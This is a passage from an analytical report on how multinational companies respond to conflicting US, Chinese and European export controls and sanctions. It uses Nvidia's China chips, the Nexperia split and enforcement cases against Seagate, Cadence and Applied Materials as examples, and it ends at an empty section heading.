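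The blocking statute has had little effect on such decisions, in large part because the fine is small compared with the US profits at risk. German law caps it at €500,000. For a telephone company that earns €1 billion a year in the United States, a one-in-2,000 chance of losing a year of that profit has an expected cost of €500,000. If the risk is any higher, the company would rather pay the fine. The more serious threat is that a court can annul the termination, but the proportionality test weakens this threat for the companies under most pressure, because a company with more US business has more to lose by keeping its Iranian customer and so a better argument for dropping it.

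The blocking statute also gives companies a reason to conceal their motives. Telekom made its motive fairly easy to guess by cutting off at least five Iranian customers within days of the sanctions. A more careful company would wait, or leave Iran altogether and cite reputation or the risk of money laundering. Verdier reports that the legal scholar Emmanuel Breen calls such behaviour "covert compliance" and thinks the statute may increase over-compliance. A company that can't be seen to follow the US list name by name has a reason to stop serving the whole country. The $530 that would have persuaded the distributor to check its buyer therefore has the intended effect only if the refused customer can prove why the company refused.

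The ruling also came slowly. The court gave it in December 2021, eleven months after the last of Telekom's notice periods had run out.

US sanctions achieved much of their immediate aim in these cases, since a gas project lost its leading foreign investor and Iranian banks lost services. European companies helped to carry out a policy that their own governments opposed. Most of the harm fell on Iran, including Iranians with no part in the nuclear programme, and the EU lost much of the trade it had hoped would keep Iran in the deal. A Chinese blocking order might work better. Telekom faced a large threat from the US and a small one from the EU, whereas a company with half its sales in China would face large threats from both the US and China, given the penalties in Decree 835.

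### Nvidia stops selling chips that Washington had allowed

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Hopper is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the H200. The company had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

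Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and had not withdrawn that approval. The halt therefore went beyond what US rules required.

Pressure from Washington is one possible explanation, and the timing fits. The day before Kress's announcement, BIS had announced its controls on rented computing power and new licence requirements for some advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for months to be allowed to sell the H200, had resigned the previous week amid allegations about his personal conduct. US authorities were asking at the time how Nvidia had policed its sales. On the day of Kress's announcement, the board set up a standing committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite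 US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the board's chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times that the new committee was a response to US government pressure. The dates give his view some support, although Global Times is a state newspaper and has an interest in blaming Washington. On 22 November, five days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly demanded to know who at Nvidia had overseen compliance. That demand came too late to have caused the halt, though earlier private ones might have.

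The evidence that Beijing limited the sales is firmer. China had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on US technology, and Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be 100,000 chips, a sixth of the number stored in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more.

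Beijing's restrictions alone would probably have reduced sales without stopping them completely. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in a quarter when Chinese officials were already discouraging purchases, and the internet companies still wanted computing power.

Commercial doubt may account for the rest. The conditions of an H200 licence took a good deal of work to meet. The chips, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, also had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25% tariff, before going on to China. Nvidia could accept all this for a large and growing market, but had less reason to do so for one that Beijing might close or Washington might forbid, especially when every chip already sold there could become the subject of an investigation.

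The inequality from the previous section shows how the explanations could work together. Beijing's restrictions reduced V, the value of the sales that Nvidia would give up by stopping. Scrutiny in Washington raised p, the chance that officials would find and punish any violation among the licensed sales. Expected retaliation, q·R, was unusually low, because Beijing was itself keeping the product out and could hardly punish Nvidia for withholding it. On this reading, Nvidia had reason to stop without an order from either government. This is the most likely reading of the public evidence, but Nvidia's own records could overturn it. If they showed that Nvidia had let its licence applications lapse before Huang resigned, the commercial explanation would be stronger. If they showed that officials had privately told it to stop, the halt would hardly count as voluntary.

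If the halt was meant to limit China's computing power, it partly worked. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told Global Times that existing H20 and H200 chips could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for six to twelve months. He expected more difficulty with training new flagship models, which needs thousands of chips working together for months. He said companies will switch to Chinese-made chips first for running trained models, because those chips can already do much of that work. His admission about training is more credible because a Chinese commentator has reason to make the controls look futile. Beijing could also still obtain the chips in Hong Kong if it changes its mind.

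The January policy had a different aim, to let American companies earn money in China under supervision, and the halt defeated it. Nvidia lost a business worth $2.4 billion a quarter. The US Treasury lost up to $600 million a quarter, assuming the tariff would have applied to the full value of all those sales. Chinese internet companies lost a legal supply of chips they wanted. Someone must also bear the cost of the 600,000 chips in storage. Dividing $2.4 billion among them gives only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price, so most of them must belong to sales in other quarters or have no buyer yet. If Chinese customers have already paid for the chips, they bear the loss. Otherwise, Nvidia or its distributors do.

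### Dividing a company: TikTok and Nexperia

A company that wants to obey two governments can split itself in two, but both governments may have to approve the split. A 2024 US law, for example, required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores. The law also barred the separated business from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses what each user sees. China had put personalised recommendation technology on its list of restricted exports in August 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to transfer the algorithm to a buyer.

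In this case China was the controlling government and enforced its rule through ByteDance. The rule could not stop Washington from forcing a separation, but it let Beijing decide whether a buyer would get a working product or an app without its most valuable part, so the two governments ended up negotiating the terms. If Beijing wanted a say over where the technology went, the rule gave it one. The burden fell on ByteDance, which had to give up control of a business to satisfy one government and needed the other's consent to do it.

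Nexperia split up without anyone agreeing to it. The company, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes the simple transistors and diodes that go into almost every car and electronic device. It grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips, and the Chinese technology company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion. Factories in Hamburg and Manchester made the wafers, the thin discs of silicon that hold the circuits, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, packaged and tested them. About 70% of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

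Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule that BIS issued in September 2025 threatened to bring Nexperia under the same restrictions. On 30 September the Dutch economic affairs minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no government had used since 1952. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. The Dutch government said in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that it acted because the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly moved assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Zhang was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder.

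A week later, at the request of individual Nexperia board members, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang and put the votes on Wingtech's shares under independent control. The Dutch government says it had no part in this. *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025), from the electronics trade publication Evertiq, reports that the court saw valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia was soundly managed.

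The US rule seems to have influenced the quarrel, though official accounts don't treat it as the cause. The Dutch government says it worked to get Nexperia exempted from the rule. When the court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found indications that Nexperia's director had changed strategy without consulting the rest of the board "under threat of upcoming sanctions measures", according to a translation in Automotive Logistics. It also found signs that he had stopped following agreements with the ministry and had limited the powers of European managers.

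China responded with an export control on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites, which cut off customers abroad from the plants that packaged most of the company's products. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025, after talks in Beijing and a trade deal between the United States and China, calling this a constructive step. Washington had also suspended the affiliates rule that month, so the US, Chinese and Dutch governments had all loosened the measures that set off the crisis.

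The company stayed divided anyway. Evertiq's *Nexperia navigates China challenges, supply chain tested* (2025) reports that Nexperia warned its supply chain could not return to normal unless its Chinese entities cooperated, and they did not. The Chinese unit could no longer get wafers from Europe, and headquarters lost access to the Chinese plants. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber said the split had severely disrupted production and endangered deliveries to customers, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026) confirms that the court kept Zhang's suspension and the share arrangement in place.

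Each half has since been rebuilding what it lost. The Chinese unit turned to Chinese wafer makers and began early production on larger wafers in July and August 2026. Its head told Yicai that its three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. Headquarters has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that headquarters asked for the Chinese unit's accounts and got no useful answer.

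Courts in both countries have issued conflicting orders in the dispute. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. Nexperia has sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they built a rival supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech denies the allegations.

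On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. According to Wingtech, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the penalty for breaching most of the obligations is €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

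Nexperia's headquarters had a parent company's legal authority over its Chinese unit and the backing of a Dutch court, but it still could not make the unit hand over a set of accounts. The unit's managers, plants and workers are all in China, subject to Chinese law and courts. A controlling government that relies on a multinational to apply its rules inside the opposing country depends on similar authority, which may last only until the opposing government objects.

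The affiliates rule was meant to stop listed companies from getting controlled goods through their subsidiaries. Its threatened effect on Nexperia at most helped separate Wingtech from the European factories. It also gave the Chinese unit a strong reason to learn to operate without them, and the price of some of the unit's new products has fallen. The Dutch government achieved its stated aim of keeping the European factories and their technology under European management, but the factories lost the use of the plants that had finished most of their output.

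Customers faced late and uncertain deliveries, and Wingtech's shareholders lost heavily. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the shares had lost more than 70% of their value since the start of the year. Revenue for the first nine months fell by 93%, and a profit of 1.5 billion yuan became a loss of 623 million. Some of the fall in revenue is presumably an accounting effect, because a company that loses control of a subsidiary normally stops counting that subsidiary's sales.

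Whether the division becomes permanent is still in dispute. Wingtech says the court-appointed officials running Nexperia proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny that they want to divide the company and say Wingtech's own actions have already separated the Chinese units. They are now asking investors about a majority or minority stake.

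The officials also argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia's ability to operate, given export controls in several countries where it does business. The US affiliates rule is based on who owns a company, and Wingtech still owns Nexperia although it can't vote its shares. Unless the US government extends the suspension again, the rule returns on 10 January 2027, which gives the officials a reason to find a buyer soon.

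## Designing products just inside the limit

To keep its customers in the opposing country without breaking the controlling government's rule or splitting itself in two, a company can change what it sells. Alder could offer a chip that scores 99 when the limit is 100. Nvidia has responded this way to each tightening of the US chip rules since October 2022. Selling such a chip isn't circumvention, because the buyer gets nothing that the rule forbids. It may still be dilution if the chip lets the buyer do what the government wanted to prevent, which depends on what the rules measure and what each chip can do.

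### How the rules score a chip

Under the 2022 rule, BIS restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these limits with two new measures.

The first, total processing performance, is how many trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Many AI chips can work on 16-bit numbers or on 8-bit ones, which are less precise but quicker to process. A chip that does 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 2,400, and so does one that does 300 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip's scores at the two lengths differ, the higher score counts.

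The score excludes the speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which includes this gain. The correct score uses half that figure and comes to about 15,800.

The second measure, performance density, is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. If the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, were divided into four equal chips, each would score about 3,950, below the main limit of 4,800, but would have the same density as the original. The table shows how the two measures work together for a data-centre chip going to China.

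| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | To notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Nothing under these tests |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | To notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
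| 1,600 to 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Nothing under these tests |
| Below 1,600 | Any | Nothing under these tests |

BIS normally refused the licences. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as most gaming chips, unless they scored 4,800 or more.

### From the A800 to the H20

Nvidia's first designs for China, the A800 and H800, were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia cut the speed of these links from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. That put the chips under one of the two limits set in 2022, and a chip had to exceed both to be restricted. Allen, a policy analyst who gave written testimony to a House committee, describes the H800 as a degraded H100 that Nvidia developed specifically to comply with those controls.

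Slow links mainly hamper training, when thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, but the effect turned out to be small. A year later, BIS concluded that some chips outside its rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. The 2023 rule dropped the connection speed test, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and both chips then needed a licence.

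Two weeks after the rule was published, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three replacement chips, the H20, L20 and L2. BIS had discussed the new measures at length with its industry advisory committees, which may help explain how Nvidia moved so quickly.

Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives specifications from a reseller's listing, and the scores follow from them:

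- The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 line. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* puts its density at 2.9, under the 3.2 that applies to chips in that range.
- The L20 does 119.5 trillion and scores 1,912. To have a density below 3.2, it needs about 600 square millimetres of silicon.
- The L2 does 96.5 trillion and scores 1,544, just under 1,600, where density stops mattering.

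Two of the three chips are within 4% of a line in the table, and nobody would arrive at those numbers by accident.

Because of the density test, Nvidia used a very large piece of silicon in the H20 to deliver 15% of the H100's processing power. The H20's score of 2,368 and density of 2.9 imply an area of a little over 800 square millimetres, and a smaller chip with the same power would have been too dense. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as a modified H100 with fewer processing cores. Nvidia couldn't have made a larger, faster chip instead, because one scoring 4,700 would need almost 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to stay below a density of 1.6.

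### What the H20 kept

The 2023 tests measured processing power and chip area but not memory. They also no longer measured connection speed, so Nvidia could restore the fast links it had removed from the H800. The table compares the H20 with the H100. The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, and the H20 figures come from Tom's Hardware and Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*.

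| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Total processing performance | About 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast the chip reads its memory) | 3.35 terabytes a second | 4.0 terabytes a second |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 900 gigabytes a second | 900 gigabytes a second |

Memory bandwidth matters most when a company runs a finished model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, the H20 can read those 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 writes about 19% faster for a single user. The H20's weak processing hardly matters here, because each parameter takes about two operations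 per token. At 8 bits, the H20 could do the arithmetic for more than 2,000 tokens a second if memory bandwidth didn't limit it.

The H100's extra processing power becomes useful when many users share each reading of the model. On the same simplified arithmetic, which ignores the memory each conversation uses, the H100 pulls ahead at about 45 simultaneous users. Published comparisons fit this pattern. Patel and colleagues report that one of the new chips outperforms the H100 by more than 20% in running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that, at its peak, the H20 produces 20% more tokens a second than the H100, and that it has shorter delays between tokens when few users share the chip.

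The H20 was therefore poorly suited to training large models but very good for running them. This distinction mattered less to officials in 2023 than two years later, when the newest models did much more of their computing while answering questions.

### Washington changes its mind about the H20 and the H200

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, seventeen months after the chip's design became public. Nvidia announced $5.5 billion in costs from cancelled orders, according to Newsio's *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter’*. Nvidia also began work on two more chips for China, the B30 and B40. The Congressional Research Service says that the B30 was to use ordinary graphics memory instead of the H20's fast memory, a type that BIS had restricted in 2024.

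By August the government had reversed itself and was approving H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service questions whether this arrangement is legal, because the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports and the export control statute forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing licences.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule, under which BIS would review applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

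This time officials set the limit to fit existing products. The H200 scores about 15,800, and BIS names it in the rule along with AMD's MI325X, which appears to fall just under 21,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The H200's score is 6.6 times the 2,400 threshold that Nvidia designed the H20 to meet and 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. The think tank IFP says the H200 exceeds the earlier threshold almost tenfold, which is true of the one set at 1,600.

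However, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Trump declined to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a China-specific version of the newer Blackwell chip.

The licence requires the applicant to protect US orders and to certify that making the chips will not take factory capacity from American customers anywhere in the world. The buyer must screen its own customers and secure the site, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples there before each shipment leaves.

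Two of the conditions remove the incentive to design chips just inside the limit. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China may not exceed half of shipments to US users. A new chip designed only for China, scoring 20,900, would fail the first condition, and its quota under the second would be zero because it would have no American buyers.

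The laboratory test also brings in money. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to import the chips from Taiwan first. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 put the 25% tariff on such imports, unless they help to build up the US technology supply chain. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the two groups of chips it applies to. One has scores from 14,000 to 17,500 and includes the H200. The other has scores from 20,800 to 21,100 and presumably includes AMD's chip. Tang and Tran regard the tariff as the reason for routing the chips through an American laboratory, while BIS says that an independent test confirms what the exporter has said about the chip. Both explanations may be right. An import tariff probably also avoids the legal doubts about the 15% share, since it is neither a tax on exports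 nor a licence fee.

A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia later shipped some under licence but halted those shipments in November, as the previous section described.

### Is a limit a promise?

Nvidia defended the H20 by saying it obeyed the rules as written. "We follow the government's directions to the letter," a company representative said in April 2025, according to Newsio. The House committee on China had just opened an investigation and described a year of H20 sales as effectively a "loophole". Nvidia replied that if the government objected to its exports, "it would instruct us".

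There are good reasons for this view. BIS set numerical limits rather than asking companies to judge which chips might help China's armed forces. Numerical limits let companies plan products years ahead and let customers know what they can buy. Vague rules also lead companies to refuse lawful business, as the previous section described. BIS said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade when writing the original controls, which implies that it accepted some sales below the limits.

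A remark by BIS in the 2023 rule also supports Nvidia. An industry commenter had argued that companies' sophisticated compliance programmes made further controls less necessary. BIS answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written" and could not replace regulation. In other words, officials regarded closing gaps in the rules as their own job and did not expect companies to do it.

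Critics answer that a company that knows why a limit exists can use that knowledge to defeat it. BIS had explained at length that it wanted to keep China from using advanced chips to build AI that could improve weapons, military planning and surveillance. In their view, a design team that reads those reasons, then finds and preserves the features officials forgot to measure, is working against the control, even if every data sheet is accurate.

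This criticism fits the H800 much better than the H20. In 2022 and 2023 BIS was mainly worried about training, and the H800 lost little of what mattered for it. The H20 had 85% less processing power than the H100, which made it much less capable for training. The 2023 rule did mention the "deployment" of AI models as well as their development, and the H20 was excellent for deployment. But BIS described the tests as meant to identify chips useful for training, so a company could reasonably have concluded that BIS had left memory out on purpose.

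By the definitions used here, the H800 is close to dilution, while the H20 was nearer to compliance, at least when Nvidia designed it. The H20's position changed as running models became more important. A company acting in good faith could have designed it in 2023 and still had to ask by 2025 whether the reasons for the rule now covered it.

The limit also gave companies less certainty than Nvidia suggested. BIS said in 2023 that it would keep reviewing the controls and might need to re-evaluate numerical limits over time, so a company that built its plans on a number risked having that number change. Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge resulted partly from that risk. A chip's score also settles only whether the chip itself needs a licence, not whether a particular buyer may have it. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued in April 2025 that BIS could block H20 shipments at once under an existing rule on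 the buyer's use of chips, and that Nvidia had a duty to investigate deals that raised legal red flags.

Officials' later decisions weaken the argument that companies should follow the purpose of the controls. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that selling the chip there under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Nvidia had refused to sell the H20 in 2023 out of respect for the government's aims, it would have given up sales that the government itself approved in 2025 in return for a share of the proceeds. A company can hardly be expected to serve a purpose that changes this often, although Nvidia lobbied for some of the changes and can't claim it had no part in them.

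A controlling government can tolerate companies designing to the limit because they do it openly. Nvidia announces its chips, resellers list the specifications, and officials can easily calculate the score. BIS took about a year to respond to the A800 and H800, and the government took seventeen months to respond to the H20. The damage is roughly what the company sells before the government responds. Officials can reduce it by revising limits faster or by measuring more aspects of a chip's performance, as they did when they added memory bandwidth in 2026.

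The opposing government may dislike these products too. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and then effectively blacklisted the B40. Beijing can easily present a chip weakened to satisfy Washington as second-rate or suspect, especially when Chinese companies are trying to sell their own.

### Limits that depend on the buyer

Chipmaking tools are a harder case, because the same machine can fall on either side of the limit, depending on how it is used. ASML was selling its older deep ultraviolet machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, long before the chip controls, so it can't have designed them to escape the rules. But a factory can use these machines to make finer features than a single exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning.

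Much of the US control on tools therefore depended on what the factory made. According to the Congressional Research Service, US licensing guidance for SMIC restricted technology for chips below the 10-nanometre generation but required no licence for the 14-nanometre generation and older ones. To comply with a limit like that, a toolmaker has to find out how the customer will use the tool, rather than adjust the tool itself, and that use may change after delivery.

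Customers can also keep their own products just inside the limit. ChangXin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory-chip maker, reportedly recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell outside the October 2022 controls, and remained able to buy American tools. If so, its suppliers could say that they had followed the rule, because the buyer provided the number that made the sales lawful.

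The argument that a limit is a promise works less well when a toolmaker relies on a customer to describe what it makes. Nvidia can measure its own chip, and BIS can check the result. The toolmaker has only the customer's word, and its engineers may see things on the factory floor that contradict it. If they do, the toolmaker is no longer just working to the limit, because it has failed to look into what its customer is making.

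The US government responded by controlling more of the machines themselves. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of equipment to the controlled list, and in December 2024 BIS extended the controls to tools that serve both old and advanced production, as well as to deep ultraviolet and multi-patterning techniques. Washington also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls more closely with its own. A limit on a machine is easier to check than a limit on its use, but it keeps tools from factories that really make only older chips. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, not counting sales through other countries. After three years of tightening, American companies still had a large business in China that depended on where officials set the limits.

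## Breaking the rule: penalties and prosecutions

A toolmaker that sells older machines to a Chinese factory may be well within the rules. Outsiders seldom see circumvention, which means supplying what the rules forbid, so the evidence comes from cases that governments have brought. Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. A company or person who admits a breach accepts the facts, sometimes by pleading guilty to a crime. A company that settles pays to end the case, with or without admitting a breach. A charge is only an accusation until a court decides. Even an admission may leave open whether the company meant to break the rules, because US officials can penalise an honest mistake, as the FedEx case showed.

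### Seagate and the two rivals that stopped

In August 2020, BIS widened the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. From then on, a seller that knew a listed Huawei company was part of the deal could need a licence even for a hard disk drive made abroad. Only three companies could supply Huawei with these drives at the time. Two promptly announced they had stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate of California, announced in September that it would continue.

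According to BIS (2023), Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, in 429 breaches between August 2020 and September 2021. Seagate became Huawei's only source of drives and signed a three-year agreement as its "strategic supplier". It also authorised more than $1 billion of credit, which BIS says let Huawei buy drives it could not otherwise have obtained.

In April 2023 Seagate settled for $300 million, agreed to several years of audits and admitted the conduct BIS described. Its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed it was complying, according to TechYes. The penalty was the largest BIS had imposed in a standalone case, but it equaled only 27% of the sales. The legal maximum was twice the value of the transactions, or $2.2 billion.

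BIS said the penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the drives, so the profit was below $150 million. But AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that Seagate is paying $15 million a quarter over five years, and the first instalment fell due two years after the sales ended. At Alder's discount rate of 10% a year, the penalty was worth about $190 million when Seagate was making the sales. If the profit was close to $150 million, a company that counted only money and foresaw this penalty would have stopped selling only if it put the chance of paying at nearly 80% or more. If it had expected the maximum penalty, a chance of less than 10% would have been enough.

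The three manufacturers faced the same rule at the same time, over the same product and customer, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as export enforcement offers. Seagate may have kept selling when its rivals withdrew because it read the rule differently. Whether the rule covered a drive depended on the machinery inside each factory, and BIS's enforcement director, John Sonderman, said exporters had to evaluate their entire manufacturing process. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) calls the restrictions complex. Seagate also announced its sales, which supports this explanation because it would hardly have done so if it expected a penalty. But its rivals' withdrawal should have warned it, and it could have applied for a licence.

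The withdrawal also made the business more valuable to Seagate, which no longer had to share Huawei's orders, so V rose in the compliance inequality. Bapat and Kwon's reasoning suggests that the government's interest in enforcement rose too, since no other supplier would have filled the orders if Seagate had refused them.

The three companies may have differed in how much they depended on Huawei, what machinery they used or what legal advice they received, and the comparison does not control for these differences. With only three companies, one executive's judgement could also explain the result. But two of them obeyed the rule, which shows that a manufacturer in this market could do so.

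### Cadence sells to a military university

Cadence Design Systems, of San Jose, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, subject to a judge's approval, and settled a parallel civil case with BIS. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Central Military Commission. BIS had listed the university in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

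The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* sets out what the company admitted. On the day of the listing, its export control officer emailed staff in the United States and China to say that sales to the university would now need licences. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias, and the company admitted at least 59 unlawful exports up to September 2020. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to keep the university's real name out of English-language references because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees of the subsidiary hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff. Those who made the sales earned commissions tied to quotas.

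Cadence could not blame all of this on its Chinese sales staff. In September 2020 it ended the subsidiary's business with the alias because the alias was linked to the university. A month later, knowing that earlier exports had reached the university unlawfully, it agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip company closely associated with the same customer. Cadence put Phytium on hold in March 2021 after an internal compliance review, a month before BIS listed Phytium too.

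In its account, the Justice Department doesn't say how investigators learned of the sales, but it says Cadence failed to disclose them voluntarily. Early argues that large penalties encourage companies to report themselves. Cadence knew enough by September 2020 to drop the customer, but still did not come forward. It received only partial credit for cooperating, partly because it did not take the initiative to arrange interviews with some of its employees in China.

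Cadence agreed to pay $140.6 million in total, after each agency credited part of what the company paid the other, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). The plea agreement put the unlawful sales at $45.3 million, according to a news report that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reproduced, so the total was about 3.1 times those sales. It could exceed the civil limit of twice the sales because it combined a civil penalty with criminal penalties.

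### Applied Materials finishes its machines in South Korea

Applied Materials sold 180 tools to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. The case against Applied Materials concerned ion implanters, machines that drive charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. On 25 September 2020 BIS told the company by letter that many exports to SMIC now needed a licence, and in December it added SMIC to the Entity List.

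BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) quotes the company's internal messages, which give an unusually close view of how it made the decision. Staff had begun planning that spring for possible restrictions on SMIC. They planned for a plant in Massachusetts to partly build each machine and a subsidiary in South Korea to finish it. The day after BIS's letter, a managing director told employees "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. Between March 2021 and June 2022, the company shipped equipment for 54 implanters from Korea to SMIC without a licence. Including two attempted shipments, BIS put the total value at about $126 million.

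Senior executives knew about the Korean route and gave it high priority. The company's trade compliance group had told them it was lawful, reasoning that a machine "substantially transformed" in Korea counted as foreign-made. That test comes from customs law, not the export regulations. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block when a shipment passed the compliance group's checklist. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law, but held that the machines were still American because production began in the United States and virtually all the parts came from there.

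Applied tried to work up to the limit and crossed it. Officials can measure an H20 chip, but they don't learn of a company's legal theory about where a machine comes from until somebody asks. Applied was seeking licences to ship the same kind of equipment directly from Massachusetts, so it had an obvious opportunity to ask BIS about Korea, and the order gives no sign that it did.

The messages show that the company was in a hurry because competitors were pursuing SMIC's business. "SMIC has several of our competitors knocking on their door," the managing director wrote in January 2021. Losing the implanter business would have cost the company $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue, and losing SMIC altogether would have cost more than $1 billion a year.

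The order doesn't specify what prompted the investigation. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, exactly twice the value of the equipment. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies that amount as the legal maximum. According to TrendForce, the company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had closed their inquiries without action.

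### The charges against three people tied to Super Micro

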